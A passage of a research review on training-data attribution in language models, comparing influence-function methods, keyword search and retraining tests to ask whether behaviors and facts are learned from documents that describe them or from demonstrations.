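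No one seems to have repeated the Astrobia test on a newer model, but Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a related one on Qwen3.5-4B in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*. They taught it 50 invented functions, each of which returns the same value whatever the input. The training documents state what a function returns and show some examples. None of them use the wording of the queries, which is "The output of f(67) is," with an invented name in place of "f."

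The researchers then added a decoy for every real document. Each decoy is a single line that copies the query's wording and ends in the right answer, but names a different function. They measured recall, the share of a function's real documents that a method ranks at the top. If a function has 10 real documents, the top means the top 10. The table gives recall for EK-FAC, the approximation that Grosse and colleagues used.

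| How the document is scored | Recall without decoys | Recall with decoys |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 0.59 | 0.06 |
| Sum over all tokens | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Average of the 10 highest-scoring tokens | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Log-odds loss, average over all tokens | 1.00 | 0.18 |
| Log-odds loss, sum over all tokens | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Log-odds loss, average of the top 10 tokens | 1.00 | 1.00 |

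With standard scoring, the decoys pushed almost all of the real documents out of the top ranks. Much of this effect is due to length rather than wording. The decoys have about 12 tokens and the real documents about 250, so averaging shrinks the contribution of the few relevant tokens far more in a real document. Just replacing the average with a sum raises recall from 0.06 to 0.44. This problem affects the scores of Grosse and colleagues less because their sequences were all the same length.

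Averaging could favor descriptions, because a one-sentence description of Pangolin has little irrelevant text to dilute its score, whereas a long chat may have a lot. The bias from length could therefore be in the opposite direction to the bias from missing answer words.

The other change that Yu and colleagues made was to the loss. In the usual loss, a token that the model predicts with probability $p$ contributes a gradient of

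$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{usual}} = (1-p)\, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{log-odds}}$$

As the probability $p$ that the model assigns to a token approaches 1, the token's contribution to the influence score shrinks toward zero, even if the token states the fact in question. The log-odds loss removes the factor $1-p$ that causes this shrinkage.

This could be a serious problem for descriptions that a model has learned well. Suppose that after training on 300 descriptions, the model gives "German" a probability of 99% after "Pangolin answers in" and gives a typical word in a German chat a probability of 60%. The factor is 0.01 for the description and 0.4 for the chat, so the usual loss shrinks the contribution of the description's key token 40 times as much. The Astrobia sentences didn't have this problem because the model had never seen the fact.

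An influence score estimates how much one more copy of a sentence would change a model. A model that has already memorized the sentence would change very little, so the small score is not exactly an error. But a researcher who wants to know where a behavior came from is asking about all 300 descriptions, and the usual score could make each of them look irrelevant.

The perfect recall in the last row measures how well the method finds documents with known content, not how well it predicts the effect of removing them. A decoy might also have some real effect, since it teaches the model to end that phrase with that answer. Because the real documents contain both rules and examples, the experiment does not compare descriptions with demonstrations.

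Yu and colleagues ran a retraining test on another dataset, with a 300-million-parameter model and 50 facts. Retrained on the full data, the model got 86% of the facts right on average. They then removed about 11,500 training examples in different ways and retrained the model each time.

| Examples removed | Drop in accuracy on the 50 facts |
|---|---|
| All those labeled as stating the facts | 9 points |
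| Top-ranked by EK-FAC with the usual loss | 30 points |
| Top-ranked by EK-FAC with the log-odds loss | 44 points |

The log-odds loss thus found documents that mattered more, which is good evidence that part of the problem lies in the method. The first row is more surprising, because the model still got most of the facts right without the examples labeled as stating them. Yu and colleagues found that some of the top-ranked documents taught the general pattern of answers for a type of fact, and that removing them also hurt the model's accuracy on other facts of that type. A document that plainly states something can therefore have a low score because the model really did not depend on it.

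### Format against content

In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) tested whether gradients reflect what a question is about or how the answer looks. They rewrote questions from each of five benchmarks, including grade-school math and trivia, in seven answer formats of three kinds: true-or-false judgments, a choice among four options, and answers in JSON, a structured data format. They then compared the gradients of the answers in eight models, from families such as OLMo, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3.

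Gradients had a similarity of about 0.4 (where 1 means they point the same way) for different benchmarks in the same class of format, but about zero for the same questions in different classes of format. Kim and colleagues left out the layers that convert between words and activations, so shared answer words in those layers cannot explain the result.

If this also holds for chatbots, descriptions would be at a further disadvantage, because they are usually ordinary prose and the query is a chat. A demonstration of an unrelated behavior might even outscore a description of the behavior in the query.

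However, Kim and colleagues compared gradients directly, without the curvature matrix, and all their examples were questions with answers. When Grosse and colleagues left out the curvature, the documents they found were much less relevant, so EK-FAC may depend less on format than direct gradient comparison does. An easy check would be to rewrite the Pangolin descriptions as chats in which a user asks what Pangolin does and the assistant explains it in English. The chats would still be descriptions, but they would have the same format as the query.

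### Measuring the method's share

Meinke and Evans's teacher task can help separate the method's dependence on exact words from the model's. Replacing "male" and "female" in the descriptions with other words cut the effect on Llama-2 7B by 27%, so roughly that share of the effect depended on the trained model having seen the exact answer word.

One could compute the summed influence of the descriptions in both versions. If the sum also fell by about a quarter, the scores would reflect the model's own dependence on wording. If it fell by 90%, most of the drop would come from the scoring method, so a low score for a description that lacks the answer word would be weak evidence that the description had no effect.

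## Documents that state an answer and documents that show how to reach it

A model that finds the slope of a line correctly may have read the answer during pretraining, or it may have learned how to calculate slopes. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues used influence functions to find out which is more likely. Among large influence studies, theirs seems to come closest to comparing text that states something with text that shows how to do it. It doesn't fully match that distinction because its "procedural knowledge" category includes both documents that state a method without showing it in use and documents that show it in use.

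### Eighty questions and five million documents

The researchers studied two of Cohere's Command R models, which have 7 billion and 35 billion parameters and share the same pretraining data. They took six sequences from each training batch, which gave them 5 million documents of 512 tokens each, and scored all of them with EK-FAC.

Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as how tall the tallest mountain is, and 40 reasoning questions. Ruis and colleagues chose the factual questions so that each model got half of them right. For 20 of the reasoning questions, both models calculated the slope of a line. The other 20 were two-step arithmetic problems such as (7 − 4) × 7 for the smaller model and linear equations for the larger one. Each model also answered 20 control questions that looked similar but gave the answer in the prompt ("The slope of the line is -22. What is the slope of the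 line?").

The query was the model's whole reply, including any steps it wrote out. Replies differ in length, so the researchers divided each score by the information content of the reply:

$$\frac{\mathcal{I}_f(z_m)}{-\log p(z_c \mid z_p; \theta)}$$

For example, a document with a score of 0.1 on a reply with probability $e^{-20}$ gets 0.1/20, or 0.005.

### Where the answers ranked

For each question, Ruis and colleagues searched the 500 most influential documents for the answer, using keywords and a larger model, and checked the hits by hand. For reasoning questions, they also counted an answer as found if its steps appeared in separate documents.

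| Questions the model got right | 7 billion parameters | 35 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Factual, with the answer in the top 500 | 55% | 30% |
| Reasoning, with the answer in the top 500 | 7% (two questions) | 0% |

The 55% and 30% aren't comparable, because the larger model's questions were more obscure. One asked when the Beinecke Library opened.

Even the two reasoning hits are doubtful. One depends on a page about the order of operations that contains 5 − 3 = 2. The page was in the top 10 for 11 of the 20 arithmetic questions, so it probably ranked high because of its worked solutions rather than that one subtraction.

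For arithmetic, the sample often did contain answers, but in documents outside the top 500. The researchers found answers there to individual steps of 13 of the 20 questions. For one question they found the answers to both steps, in documents ranked 896,542nd and 4,997,351st. For slopes and linear equations, however, they found answers to only three steps. The absence of slope answers from the top ranks therefore means little, since the sample seems to have contained few of them.

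Answers to single reasoning steps also ranked high more often than the table suggests. In a wider search for the smaller model, Ruis and colleagues found 43 documents with the answer to a reasoning step, and 9 of them were in the top 0.02%. Of the 73 documents with a factual answer, 35 ranked that high. For the larger model, the figures were 4 of 7 for reasoning steps and 15 of 17 for factual answers. Factual answers were more likely to rank high for both models, but the difference is one of degree.

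### One document, many questions

If a document teaches a method, it should influence the answer to every question that needs it. Ruis and colleagues tested this by correlating the influence scores of all 5 million documents for each pair of questions. For each type of question, they used the highest correlation between a question of that type and an unrelated question as a benchmark, then counted how many pairs within the type exceeded it.

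| Type of question | Parameters | Pairs above the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes | 35 billion | 138 of 190 |
| Slopes | 7 billion | 120 of 190 |
| Two-step arithmetic | 7 billion | 84 of 190 |
| Linear equations | 35 billion | 34 of 190 |
| Facts | 7 billion | 5 of 780 |
| Facts | 35 billion | None |

A document's influence on one slope question was a good predictor of its influence on another, but this was hardly true of factual questions. The researchers concluded that superficial similarities could explain most of the correlation for linear equations, which the model also solved less reliably.

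Format also contributed to the other correlations. Two slope replies that differed only in their numbers had a correlation of 0.89. Another pair used the same method and reached the same answer but had a correlation of only 0.55, apparently because one reply had fewer line breaks. Two control questions that required no reasoning had a correlation of 0.38.

These correlations are good evidence that the models learned something reusable about slopes, but they do not show whether the models learned it from descriptions or demonstrations. A worked example with different numbers could help with every slope question, just as a formula could.

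Relative to the information in the reply, the documents' total influence was usually lower for reasoning than for facts, and it varied less from question to question. Ruis and colleagues take this to mean that the models relied less on any particular document when reasoning. But the influence on reasoning was, if anything, slightly more concentrated in the top-ranked documents. On questions the larger model got right, influence fell with rank $r$ roughly as $r^{-0.36}$ for reasoning and $r^{-0.32}$ for facts. At these rates, the 500th document would have about 11% of the first document's influence for reasoning and 14% for facts.

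That small difference may be noise. For the slope question with the steepest decline, the top document was a page about a lunar eclipse over Kiribati.

### Three ways to write down a slope

Consider three documents about slopes:

1. "To find the slope of a line, divide the change in y by the change in x."
2. "The line through (1, 2) and (3, 8) has slope (8 − 2)/(3 − 1) = 3."
3. A function in a program that takes any two points and returns `(y2 - y1) / (x2 - x1)`.

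The first is a description and the second is a demonstration. The third is a description too, like the source code in Cook and colleagues' experiments, because it contains no calculated slope. If the program applied the function to two points and recorded the result, it would also contain a demonstration.

Ruis and colleagues count all three as procedural knowledge. They describe influential documents as "demonstrating how to obtain a solution using formulae or code." The two examples they print in the body of the paper are a JavaScript function that returns the equation of a line and a multiple-choice question whose correct answer is the slope formula in symbols. But both are descriptions in the sense used here, because neither works out a slope from actual numbers.

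Cook and colleagues found that models learned a procedure better from code than from an equivalent explanation in words, although the gap was smaller in larger models. Two descriptions of the same rule can therefore have different effects, so a comparison of descriptions with demonstrations would need to vary the form of both.

Ruis and colleagues had the model Command R+ label the 500 most influential documents for each question. The 20 slope questions gave 10,000 question-document pairs, and each pair could have several labels.

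| Label | 7 billion parameters | 35 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Text that explains in words how to find the slope between two points | 2,959 | 2,747 |
| Math that calculates it | 2,490 | 3,533 |
| Code that calculates it | 1,633 | 1,150 |
| Text that mentions slopes without explaining them | 1,677 | 1,936 |

This result comes closest to counting descriptions and demonstrations, but it can't be used as a count. The math label could cover both a formula in symbols and a worked example. The researchers discarded the label closest to demonstration, which was for documents that write out their reasoning steps, because Command R+ applied it to almost everything.

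The other labels may also have been applied too broadly. The researchers searched the top 100 documents by hand and found 20 different documents that gave a method for calculating slopes, 13 in equations and 7 in code. These filled 38 of the 2,000 places on the smaller model's lists (about 2%) and 51 on the larger model's (about 3%). Command R+ gave the math label alone to 25% and 35% of the pairs in the top 500. Either the manual search missed many documents or Command R+ applied its labels to many that did not fit.

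The documents were also labeled after they were ranked. Nobody counted the slope formulas and worked examples in the rest of the sample, so we don't know how many of either ranked low. As with the paperclip articles, one kind could fill more of the top places just because it is more common.

Another problem with the query is that the larger model often began its reply by stating that a slope is the change in y divided by the change in x, before putting in the numbers. A document with the same formula would get a high score for making that sentence more likely, even if it didn't help with the arithmetic. Scoring only the calculation would give a fairer comparison.

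For factual questions, the same document can both state the answer and demonstrate the behavior of answering. The top document for the question about the tallest mountain was a list of trivia questions with answers, including that one. It states the height of Everest and also shows someone being asked a question and answering it.

### Code and mathematics near the top

Ruis and colleagues also compared the sources of the most influential documents with the whole pretraining mix. For reasoning questions, documents from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, appeared in the top 50 about 50 times as often as chance would predict for the smaller model and 62 times as often for the larger one. A collection of math and trivia appeared 24 times as often as chance would predict for the smaller model and 21 times as often for the larger one. Other code was about twice as common as expected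 for reasoning questions between ranks 5,000 and 50,000, but half as common as expected for factual questions.

The researchers take this as evidence that code matters for mathematical reasoning. But the same sources were overrepresented among the documents with the most negative influence, which weakens that evidence. StackExchange and code were also overrepresented for the control questions, which needed no reasoning. A StackExchange page can contain an explanation, a program and a worked answer, so we can't tell from the source which of them mattered.

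### Removing influential examples

To check that their scores reflected real effects, Ruis and colleagues fine-tuned models, removed the most influential fine-tuning examples and trained again. They compared removing examples chosen by EK-FAC with removing examples chosen at random or by comparing gradients directly. Each figure below is an average over five runs.

| Test | Examples removed | Random | Gradient comparison | EK-FAC |
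|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading questions that may need arithmetic (accuracy) | 2,000 of 8,000 | 57% | 43% | 38% |
| Multiple-choice reading questions (accuracy) | 2,500 of 10,000 | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Predicting Wikipedia text (perplexity, where higher is worse) | 300 | 22.15 | 22.45 | 23.05 |

EK-FAC found examples that mattered, and did somewhat better than the method that needs less compute. However, these tests used fine-tuning data and other models. The researchers did not remove the slope formulas from the pretraining data and retrain Command R, which would have taken too much compute. They also did not remove examples by kind, so the tests cannot establish whether stating or showing a method had the larger effect.

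A more basic objection is that 5 million documents are only a sample. If the models relied on rare documents for reasoning, the sample might contain none of them, and the top documents in each list would be only the best of a weak selection. Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely, because the top documents are clearly relevant and their influence carries over between questions. They also find it implausible that a model would need rare documents to subtract small numbers.

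The models probably did not retrieve whole answers. Even if the slope must be a whole number, two points with coordinates up to 100 allow millions of different questions, and a model is unlikely to have read the answers to most of them. But it could have memorized the results of individual steps, since there are only about 10,000 subtractions with numbers of that size.

The analysis also left out the fine-tuning data, even though fine-tuned versions of the models generated the replies. Worked examples in that data might enable a model to use formulas from pretraining. Cook and colleagues found a similar effect when they trained models first on the code of many programs and then on worked examples of only some of them. The models could then also run some of the programs for which they had seen only the code. In that case, an influence search limited to pretraining data would identify the formulas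 as influential but miss the examples that made them usable.

### Influence within worked solutions

In *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?*, Kou, Tian and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 17,000 math and coding problems with long solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. They then scored this data by its influence on the average log-probability of 100 correct answers.

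Hard math and coding problems had the most influence on math, while easy coding problems had the most influence on coding. The researchers then replaced easy math problems with hard ones and hard coding problems with easy ones. After retraining, the model's accuracy rose from 10% to 20% on the 2024 AIME, a high school math competition, and from 33.8% to 35.3% on a coding benchmark.

The doubling amounts to three more correct answers out of 30. The opposite change, which should have lowered scores, also raised the AIME score slightly, to 13%, though it cut coding accuracy to 30%. The rankings also depended a lot on which correct answers made up the query. When the query used 50 answers instead of 100, the new ranking correlated with the original at 0.70 for math and 0.60 for code.

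Kou and colleagues also measured the influence of single passages, by deleting a passage $y$ from an example and scoring what was left:

$$\mathcal{I}_f(y) = \mathcal{I}_f(z_m) - \mathcal{I}_f(z_m \text{ without } y)$$

Passages containing a search for another approach after the right answer had a positive influence, although other researchers had considered them a waste of effort. Retraining without them lowered accuracy on a set of 500 math problems from 77.2% to 73.8%. The experiment did not include a comparison run with the same amount of other text removed, so part of the drop could be due to the solutions being shorter.

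The most influential tokens in math solutions were connecting words such as "Wait" and "Therefore." In code, they were mostly structural markers, such as headings and function definitions.

All of this data consists of solved problems, so the results concern which parts of a demonstration matter. But they suggest a way to study mixed documents. One could rescore a textbook page with only the formula deleted, then with only the worked example deleted. Each change from the original score would estimate the deleted part's influence in its context, which token scores alone cannot do.

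### Four kinds of arithmetic text

The most recent experiment on arithmetic controlled the kinds of document from the start. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, trained models with 86 million and 152 million parameters from scratch, half on web text and half on arithmetic. The arithmetic came in four kinds, in equal amounts. For the problem "start with 17, multiply by 2, add 6," they looked like this:

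- **Worked examples** gave the problem and its steps in the format of the test.
- **Verbal procedures** gave the same steps and results in sentences.
- **Code traces** gave them as lines of a program, with each result in a comment.
- **Primitive facts** gave single operations on other numbers, such as 88 × 2 = 176.

The test had 200 problems in which the model had to add first and then multiply, an order that never appeared in training.

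Lee and colleagues scored the data with MAGIC, a method that traces a document's effect through the training steps. In principle, this accounts for the training history that an ordinary influence function ignores. But over a full training run of 30,518 steps, the numbers overflowed, and a corrected version hardly predicted the results of retraining (correlations of about 0.2, where 1 is perfect). Over stretches of 100 steps, the method worked well, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.99 in the larger model.

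The researchers then deleted one kind of text at a time and continued training a model that had just begun to solve the test problems.

| Text removed | Test problems solved, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Random selection | 148 |
| Verbal procedures | 144 |
| Code traces | 139 |
| Primitive facts | 126 |
| Worked examples | 0 |

All four kinds of text are demonstrations, so this result doesn't show that demonstrating works better than describing. Even the verbal procedures carry out a calculation with particular numbers, and none of the text states a general rule. The worked examples also had the advantage of sharing the test's format. Some of these models solved up to 99% of problems in a familiar format but at most 2% of the same problems in ordinary English.

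Worked examples and primitive facts each appeared more than twice as often as expected among the 5% of text with the most helpful scores, and equally often among the 5% with the most harmful scores. StackExchange text showed the same pattern in the Command R models. A researcher who looked only at the most helpful text would see that these kinds of text have strong effects, but would miss that the effects largely cancel out.

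The four kinds ranked in the same order by their share of the most helpful text as they did in the deletion test. With only four kinds, this would happen by chance one time in 24.

When Lee and colleagues changed the random seed, batch size or optimizer, scores for individual blocks of text showed almost no correlation between runs (−0.01 to 0.09), but the pattern for each kind of text stayed much the same. Ruis and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.02 between their two models' scores for the same question, yet documents with slope formulas ranked near the top for both models. Attributing a behavior to a kind of document may therefore be more reliable than attributing it to particular documents.

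Testing descriptions in this setup would require a fifth kind of text that explains how to do a two-step calculation without working through an example. Cook and colleagues' results suggest that such text would have little effect by itself, so some of the explained procedures would also need worked examples. Lee and colleagues have released their code and checkpoints, and the models are small enough to retrain for every comparison.

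## Corpora with one property removed

Lee and colleagues generated their arithmetic text themselves, so they knew which kinds their models had read. With ordinary text, researchers have to find the documents that could have taught a model something, then check that the model did learn it from them. Sindlinger and colleagues did both before testing whether influence methods could find those documents.

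These studies examined grammar and facts rather than chatbot behavior. A sentence that uses "himself" correctly is an instance of a grammatical rule, much as a demonstration is an instance of a behavior. The sentence "Warsaw is the capital of Poland" is more like a description, because it states a fact.

### Training with and without the sentences

The researchers trained GPT-2-style models from scratch on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens of openly licensed English text. They chose four grammatical patterns and wrote a filter for each one:

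- **Reflexives:** "The boy hurt himself," not "The boy hurt herself."
- **Polarity items** (words such as "anymore" that usually need a negation): "I'm not playing anymore," not "I'm playing anymore."
- **Quantifiers after "there":** "There are few cars," not "There are all cars."
- **Question phrases:** "Which girls ran?" not "Which ran girls?"

For each pattern, the researchers trained two models from the same starting weights, one on the whole corpus and the other on the corpus without the sentences that the filter caught. They then gave both models pairs of sentences like those above and kept the pairs where only the model trained on the whole corpus gave the correct sentence a higher probability than the incorrect one. The removed sentences presumably caused the models to differ on these pairs.

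The facts came from the BEAR benchmark, which words each fact in three ways and offers a list of possible answers. A model counted as having learned a fact if it ranked the right answer first for all three wordings. The researchers used only facts whose two entities, such as Warsaw and Poland, appeared together in at least ten sentences. To remove a fact, they deleted every sentence that mentioned both entities. They also deleted sentences that mentioned just one, unless that entity appeared in at least 30,000 sentences. Because the main corpus supported few of the facts, they repeated the experiment with 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia.

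The table gives the results for the largest models.

| Property | Full model | Filtered model | Only the full model right | Only the filtered model right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexives | 75.0% | 49.9% | 354 of 1,000 | 103 |
| Polarity items | 86.0% | 54.0% | 33 of 100 | 1 |
| Quantifiers | 98.1% | 91.3% | 69 of 1,000 | 1 |
| Question phrases | 58.7% | 44.5% | 191 of 1,000 | 49 |
| Facts, main corpus | 18.8% | 15.1% | 52 of 601 | 30 |
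| Facts, Wikipedia | 20.5% | 17.3% | 261 of 3,221 | 158 |

Removing the sentences clearly mattered for grammar, but the evidence that it mattered for facts is much weaker. On Wikipedia, the filtered model learned 158 facts that the full model did not. Sindlinger and colleagues think some of these gains came from removing wrong answers. A model that has read little about Warsaw, for example, is less likely to name it as the capital of the Czech Republic. The two models also read their data in different orders, and the researchers trained each only once, so chance probably explains some of the differences in both directions. If so, some of the 261 facts in the test did not depend on the removed sentences.

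### Subtracting the wrong sentence

The usual way to trace "The boy hurt himself" is to rank training sentences by their influence on it. But a sentence could rank high because it makes "boy" or "hurt" more likely, which has nothing to do with reflexives. Sindlinger and colleagues therefore also computed a contrast score:

$$\Delta\mathcal{I}(z_m) = \mathcal{I}(z_m, s^+) - \mathcal{I}(z_m, s^-)$$

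where $z_m$ is the training sentence, $s^+$ is the correct test sentence and $s^-$ is the wrong one.

Suppose that "The boy hurt his friend" has an influence of 0.30 on the correct sentence and 0.28 on the wrong one, while "The king blamed himself" has 0.15 and 0.03. (These scores are invented.) Ranking by influence on the correct sentence puts the sentence about the friend first. The contrast score is the difference between the two influences, which is 0.02 for the friend and 0.12 for the king, so ranking by contrast puts the sentence about the king first.

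The subtraction works because influence is linear in the query's gradient. Without rescaling, the contrast score is the influence on

$$\log p(s^+) - \log p(s^-)$$

and anything that makes both sentences equally more likely cancels out. In particular, the model reads "The boy hurt" before the two sentences diverge, so those words contribute the same gradient to each. Sindlinger and colleagues rescaled each query's gradient to length one before subtracting, however. If the two original gradients differ in length, the shared part is divided by different numbers and cancels only approximately.

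The contrast found many more of the right sentences than the plain ranking did for reflexives and polarity items. The two rankings gave similar results for the other two patterns and for facts. A plain ranking can therefore be good enough, but it would be hard to know this in advance.

The score also requires a suitable wrong sentence, which a researcher investigating an unexplained output may not have. For a chatbot's behavior, the researcher could write another reply to the same prompt, one that lacks the behavior.

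### Results by method and scale

The researchers compared three influence methods:

- **GradSim** compares gradients without correcting for curvature.
- **TrackStar** estimates the curvature from the gradients of both training sentences and queries, which reduces the weight of features that many queries share.
- **K-FAC** is EK-FAC without the step that re-estimates the curvature values.

All three compressed the gradients to save memory and scored a sample of 5 million sentences. For facts, the researchers added each fact's own sentences to the sample. For the largest models, the table shows what share of the top ten sentences by contrast score contained the pattern.

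| Pattern | GradSim | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexives | 12% | 20% | 30% |
| Polarity items | 35% | 45% | 51% |
| Quantifiers | 77% | 78% | 86% |
| Question phrases | 37% | 15% | 50% |

K-FAC was the best method for every pattern, and GradSim was generally the weakest. TrackStar was slightly better than K-FAC for facts, but at most 35% of the top ten sentences in the main corpus stated the fact, and 26% in Wikipedia.

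These figures are not a fair test of whether influence methods find instances more easily than statements. A single fact usually has far fewer sentences to find than a common grammatical pattern. The scoring for facts was also stricter than the filter, so a sentence that mentioned only Warsaw could be removed for the training comparison but count as a miss in the ranking.

BM25 is a keyword search that ranks documents by the query words they contain and gives rare words more weight. Used with the contrast, it found reflexives perfectly. That is unsurprising, because the filter picked out those sentences by words such as "himself," and the two test sentences differ only in that word. BM25 matched the best influence method for question phrases and did worse on everything else.

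Training on more text made only a modest difference for most patterns. For reflexives, though, K-FAC found a higher share of the right sentences in models trained on less text. This result is hard to trust because, at 68 million tokens, the filtered model did better than the full one (61.7% against 58.1%), so there is little reason to think the smallest full model had learned the pattern from the removed sentences.

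Shared words also explain many of the successes. For the largest model, when K-FAC found a sentence with a reflexive, it was the same reflexive as in the query 96% of the time. For polarity items the figure was 79%, so for a query with "anymore," K-FAC sometimes found sentences with "ever" or "at all" instead.

### Influential sentences that lacked the property

Many of the sentences that K-FAC ranked high for grammar contained only part of the pattern. For "The boy hurt himself," a sentence such as "The boy hurt his knee" could help, since it also matches a pronoun to "boy." Similarly, a sentence with only a negation or only a polarity item could help with polarity items.

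The misses for facts were less encouraging. In K-FAC's top ten for the Wikipedia model, 66% of sentences mentioned only one of the two entities, and 19% mentioned both. About 22% were fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." These categories overlap. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the fragments to rescaling. A few other sentences stated the same relation but with a different answer, such as another country's capital.

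Sentences that lack a property can still matter for learning it. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* tested this on 15 grammatical patterns by retraining models with 67 million parameters. For each pattern, it removed the 60,000 most influential sentences that did not contain the pattern. Accuracy fell by a median of about 12 percentage points more than it did after removing random sentences of similar length and word frequency. The drop was larger than with random removal for every pattern in all five models.

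For five patterns, the researchers also removed 60,000 sentences that did contain the pattern, and this did less damage. The comparison doesn't show that instances matter less than indirect evidence, because the researchers chose the instances at random and the other sentences for their high influence. Their filters may also have missed some instances. Still, the results show that the low shares in Sindlinger and colleagues' table are partly due to real indirect effects, not just errors.

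### Stating a fact and changing the answer

TrackStar comes from *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024). They traced thousands of factual answers through all 365 million passages in the pretraining corpus of an 8-billion-parameter model. For each method, they measured how often the top ten passages included one that stated the fact. They also trained the model for one more step on a single retrieved passage and measured how much the probability of the answer rose. The table gives the average rise across each method's top ten passages.

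| Method | Stating passage in the top ten | Rise in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | 0.83 percentage points |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11 percentage points |

Keyword search was much better at finding passages that stated the fact, but TrackStar's passages had a larger effect on the answer. Chang and colleagues got a similar result when they searched 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences. Training on sentences known to state the fact raised the answer's probability by 0.52 points, compared with 0.90 for the sentences TrackStar chose.

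A passage can make an answer more likely in several ways without stating it. The model correctly answered that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa. TrackStar's top passage was about a different Alemayehu, a professor in California, so the model may have associated the first name with Ethiopia. For a question about a Dutch poet's native language, the top passage gave his birthplace as Amsterdam, which supports the answer only if the model infers his language from his birthplace. Other passages just mentioned the answer many times. Some seem to have been noise, such as an advertisement for a gaming podcast that ranked first for a question about the city where Cadillac was founded.

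However, the test with one extra training step favors TrackStar because, like Matelsky and colleagues' measurements, it is close to what a gradient method estimates. It also undervalues passages that state a fact the model has already learned well.

Retraining gives better evidence. For *DATE-LM*, a benchmark for attribution methods, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on facts, then retrained them without the top ten examples that each method had identified. For Llama 3.1 8B, BM25's top 50 included 87% of the examples that stated the facts, while the top 50 from LESS, a gradient method, included only 4%. Yet removing LESS's examples lowered accuracy more. The retrained model got 29% of the facts right without them, compared with 39% without BM25's. The two smaller models showed the same pattern.

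Examples that didn't state a fact therefore helped the model get it right. How they helped is less clear, because some may have taught the model the question format rather than anything about the fact. Yu and colleagues found something similar when they removed documents that taught the general pattern of answers.

Chang and colleagues also found that TrackStar gave higher ranks to passages that state a fact when the model was larger or further along in training. This suggests that more capable models rely more on these passages, although the two kinds of ranking still differed a lot in the largest model.

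BM25 did worse than the influence methods on facts in Sindlinger and colleagues' contrast test, but it did much better with a plain ranking. Subtracting "Paris is in Germany" from "Paris is in France" removes "Paris" from the search and leaves only the two countries, so BM25 can't distinguish a sentence about Paris from any other sentence about France. The contrast test result therefore doesn't necessarily contradict Chang and colleagues.

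### Breaking the link between words and facts

Keyword search has an advantage in most fact-tracing tests because a document that states a fact usually shares words with the question. *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (2022) tried to reduce this advantage with invented entities, each written in four ways, two with Arabic numerals and two with Roman numerals. It also reworded the relations between the entities.

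Jiao and colleagues instead replaced some correct answers in the training data with wrong ones, though they call this paraphrasing in their introduction. For example, they changed "Italy" to "Canada" in some training examples, including one about where caciocavallo cheese was created. The fine-tuned model then made the same swap on questions it had not seen, and gave Canada as the place where Pietro Ferrero died. The task was to find the altered examples that led to such answers.

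The ranking of methods reversed. The table shows the average share of relevant examples that appeared in the top 50 for Llama 3.2 1B. Gradient similarity is the same idea as GradSim.

| Method | Older fact-tracing test | Test with swapped answers |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 86% | 24% |
| EK-FAC | 9% | 49% |
| Gradient similarity | 13% | 58% |
| Similarity of activations | 45% | 55% |

The new test changed more than the wording. It is closer to tracing a behavior to demonstrations than to tracing a fact to statements. The model had learned a habit of answering "Canada" where the truth is "Italy," and the altered examples are instances of that habit. It was not recalling a stated fact about Pietro Ferrero, since a false statement about cheese does not say where he died. Comparing activations, which requires no gradients, worked about as well as the best influence methods.

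*DataDignity* (Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier, 2026) keeps the facts and controls the wording more directly. Its dataset, FakeWiki, has 3,537 articles about invented people, places and events. Each article has paraphrases that keep the facts and other documents that put them in a different context. It also has look-alikes, which keep the topic, name and much of the wording but drop or change the facts needed to answer the test questions. A method that only matches topics would rank the look-alikes high.

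The researchers trained nine models on the collection and traced the models' answers to questions about it back to source documents. For plain questions, the best text search had a correct source in its top ten results 56% of the time, compared with 77% for a ranking model trained for the task. For indirect questions, these figures fell to 12% and 18%. The researchers did not test influence functions, so FakeWiki's results do not show whether gradients would do better.

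But its look-alikes would be useful for such a test. The contrast score changes the query and keeps the training document the same. With a look-alike, the query stays the same and the document loses only the relevant fact. Subtracting the look-alike's influence from the original article's would estimate how much the fact itself contributed, apart from the name, topic and style.

### Removing descriptions or demonstrations

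To apply Sindlinger and colleagues' design to a chatbot, researchers could use two removable sets, one with descriptions of Pangolin and one with chats in which it answers in German. They would need four models rather than two: one trained on both sets, one on each set alone, and one on neither. If either set is enough to teach the behavior, removing just one would change nothing, and without the last model researchers could easily conclude that neither set mattered.

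GPT-2-sized models trained from scratch would probably be too weak to act on descriptions, since even much larger models struggled to do so in Berglund and colleagues' experiments. Fine-tuning an existing model would be more practical. Berglund and colleagues' deletion test on LLaMA-7B already covers part of this experiment.

The choice of contrast would matter a lot. The obvious choice is to subtract the influence on an English reply from the influence on a German one. But then any German text in the training data could score high, whether or not it had anything to do with Pangolin. It would be better to keep the German reply and change the chatbot's name in the prompt:

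$$\Delta\mathcal{I}(z_m) = \mathcal{I}(z_m, \text{German reply} \mid \text{Pangolin}) - \mathcal{I}(z_m, \text{German reply} \mid \text{Aardvark})$$

Most of the influence of German vocabulary would cancel, leaving the link between the name and the language. This would also reduce the advantage demonstrations have over descriptions just from containing German words.

Look-alikes could help with differences in format. For a German chat, the look-alike would be the same chat with an English reply. For the sentence describing Pangolin, it could be "Pangolin answers in full." Suppose the chat scores 0.30 and its look-alike 0.25, while the description scores 0.06 and its look-alike 0.01. The chat's raw score is five times the description's, but subtracting the look-alike's score leaves 0.05 in both cases, which is the contribution of the link between Pangolin and German.

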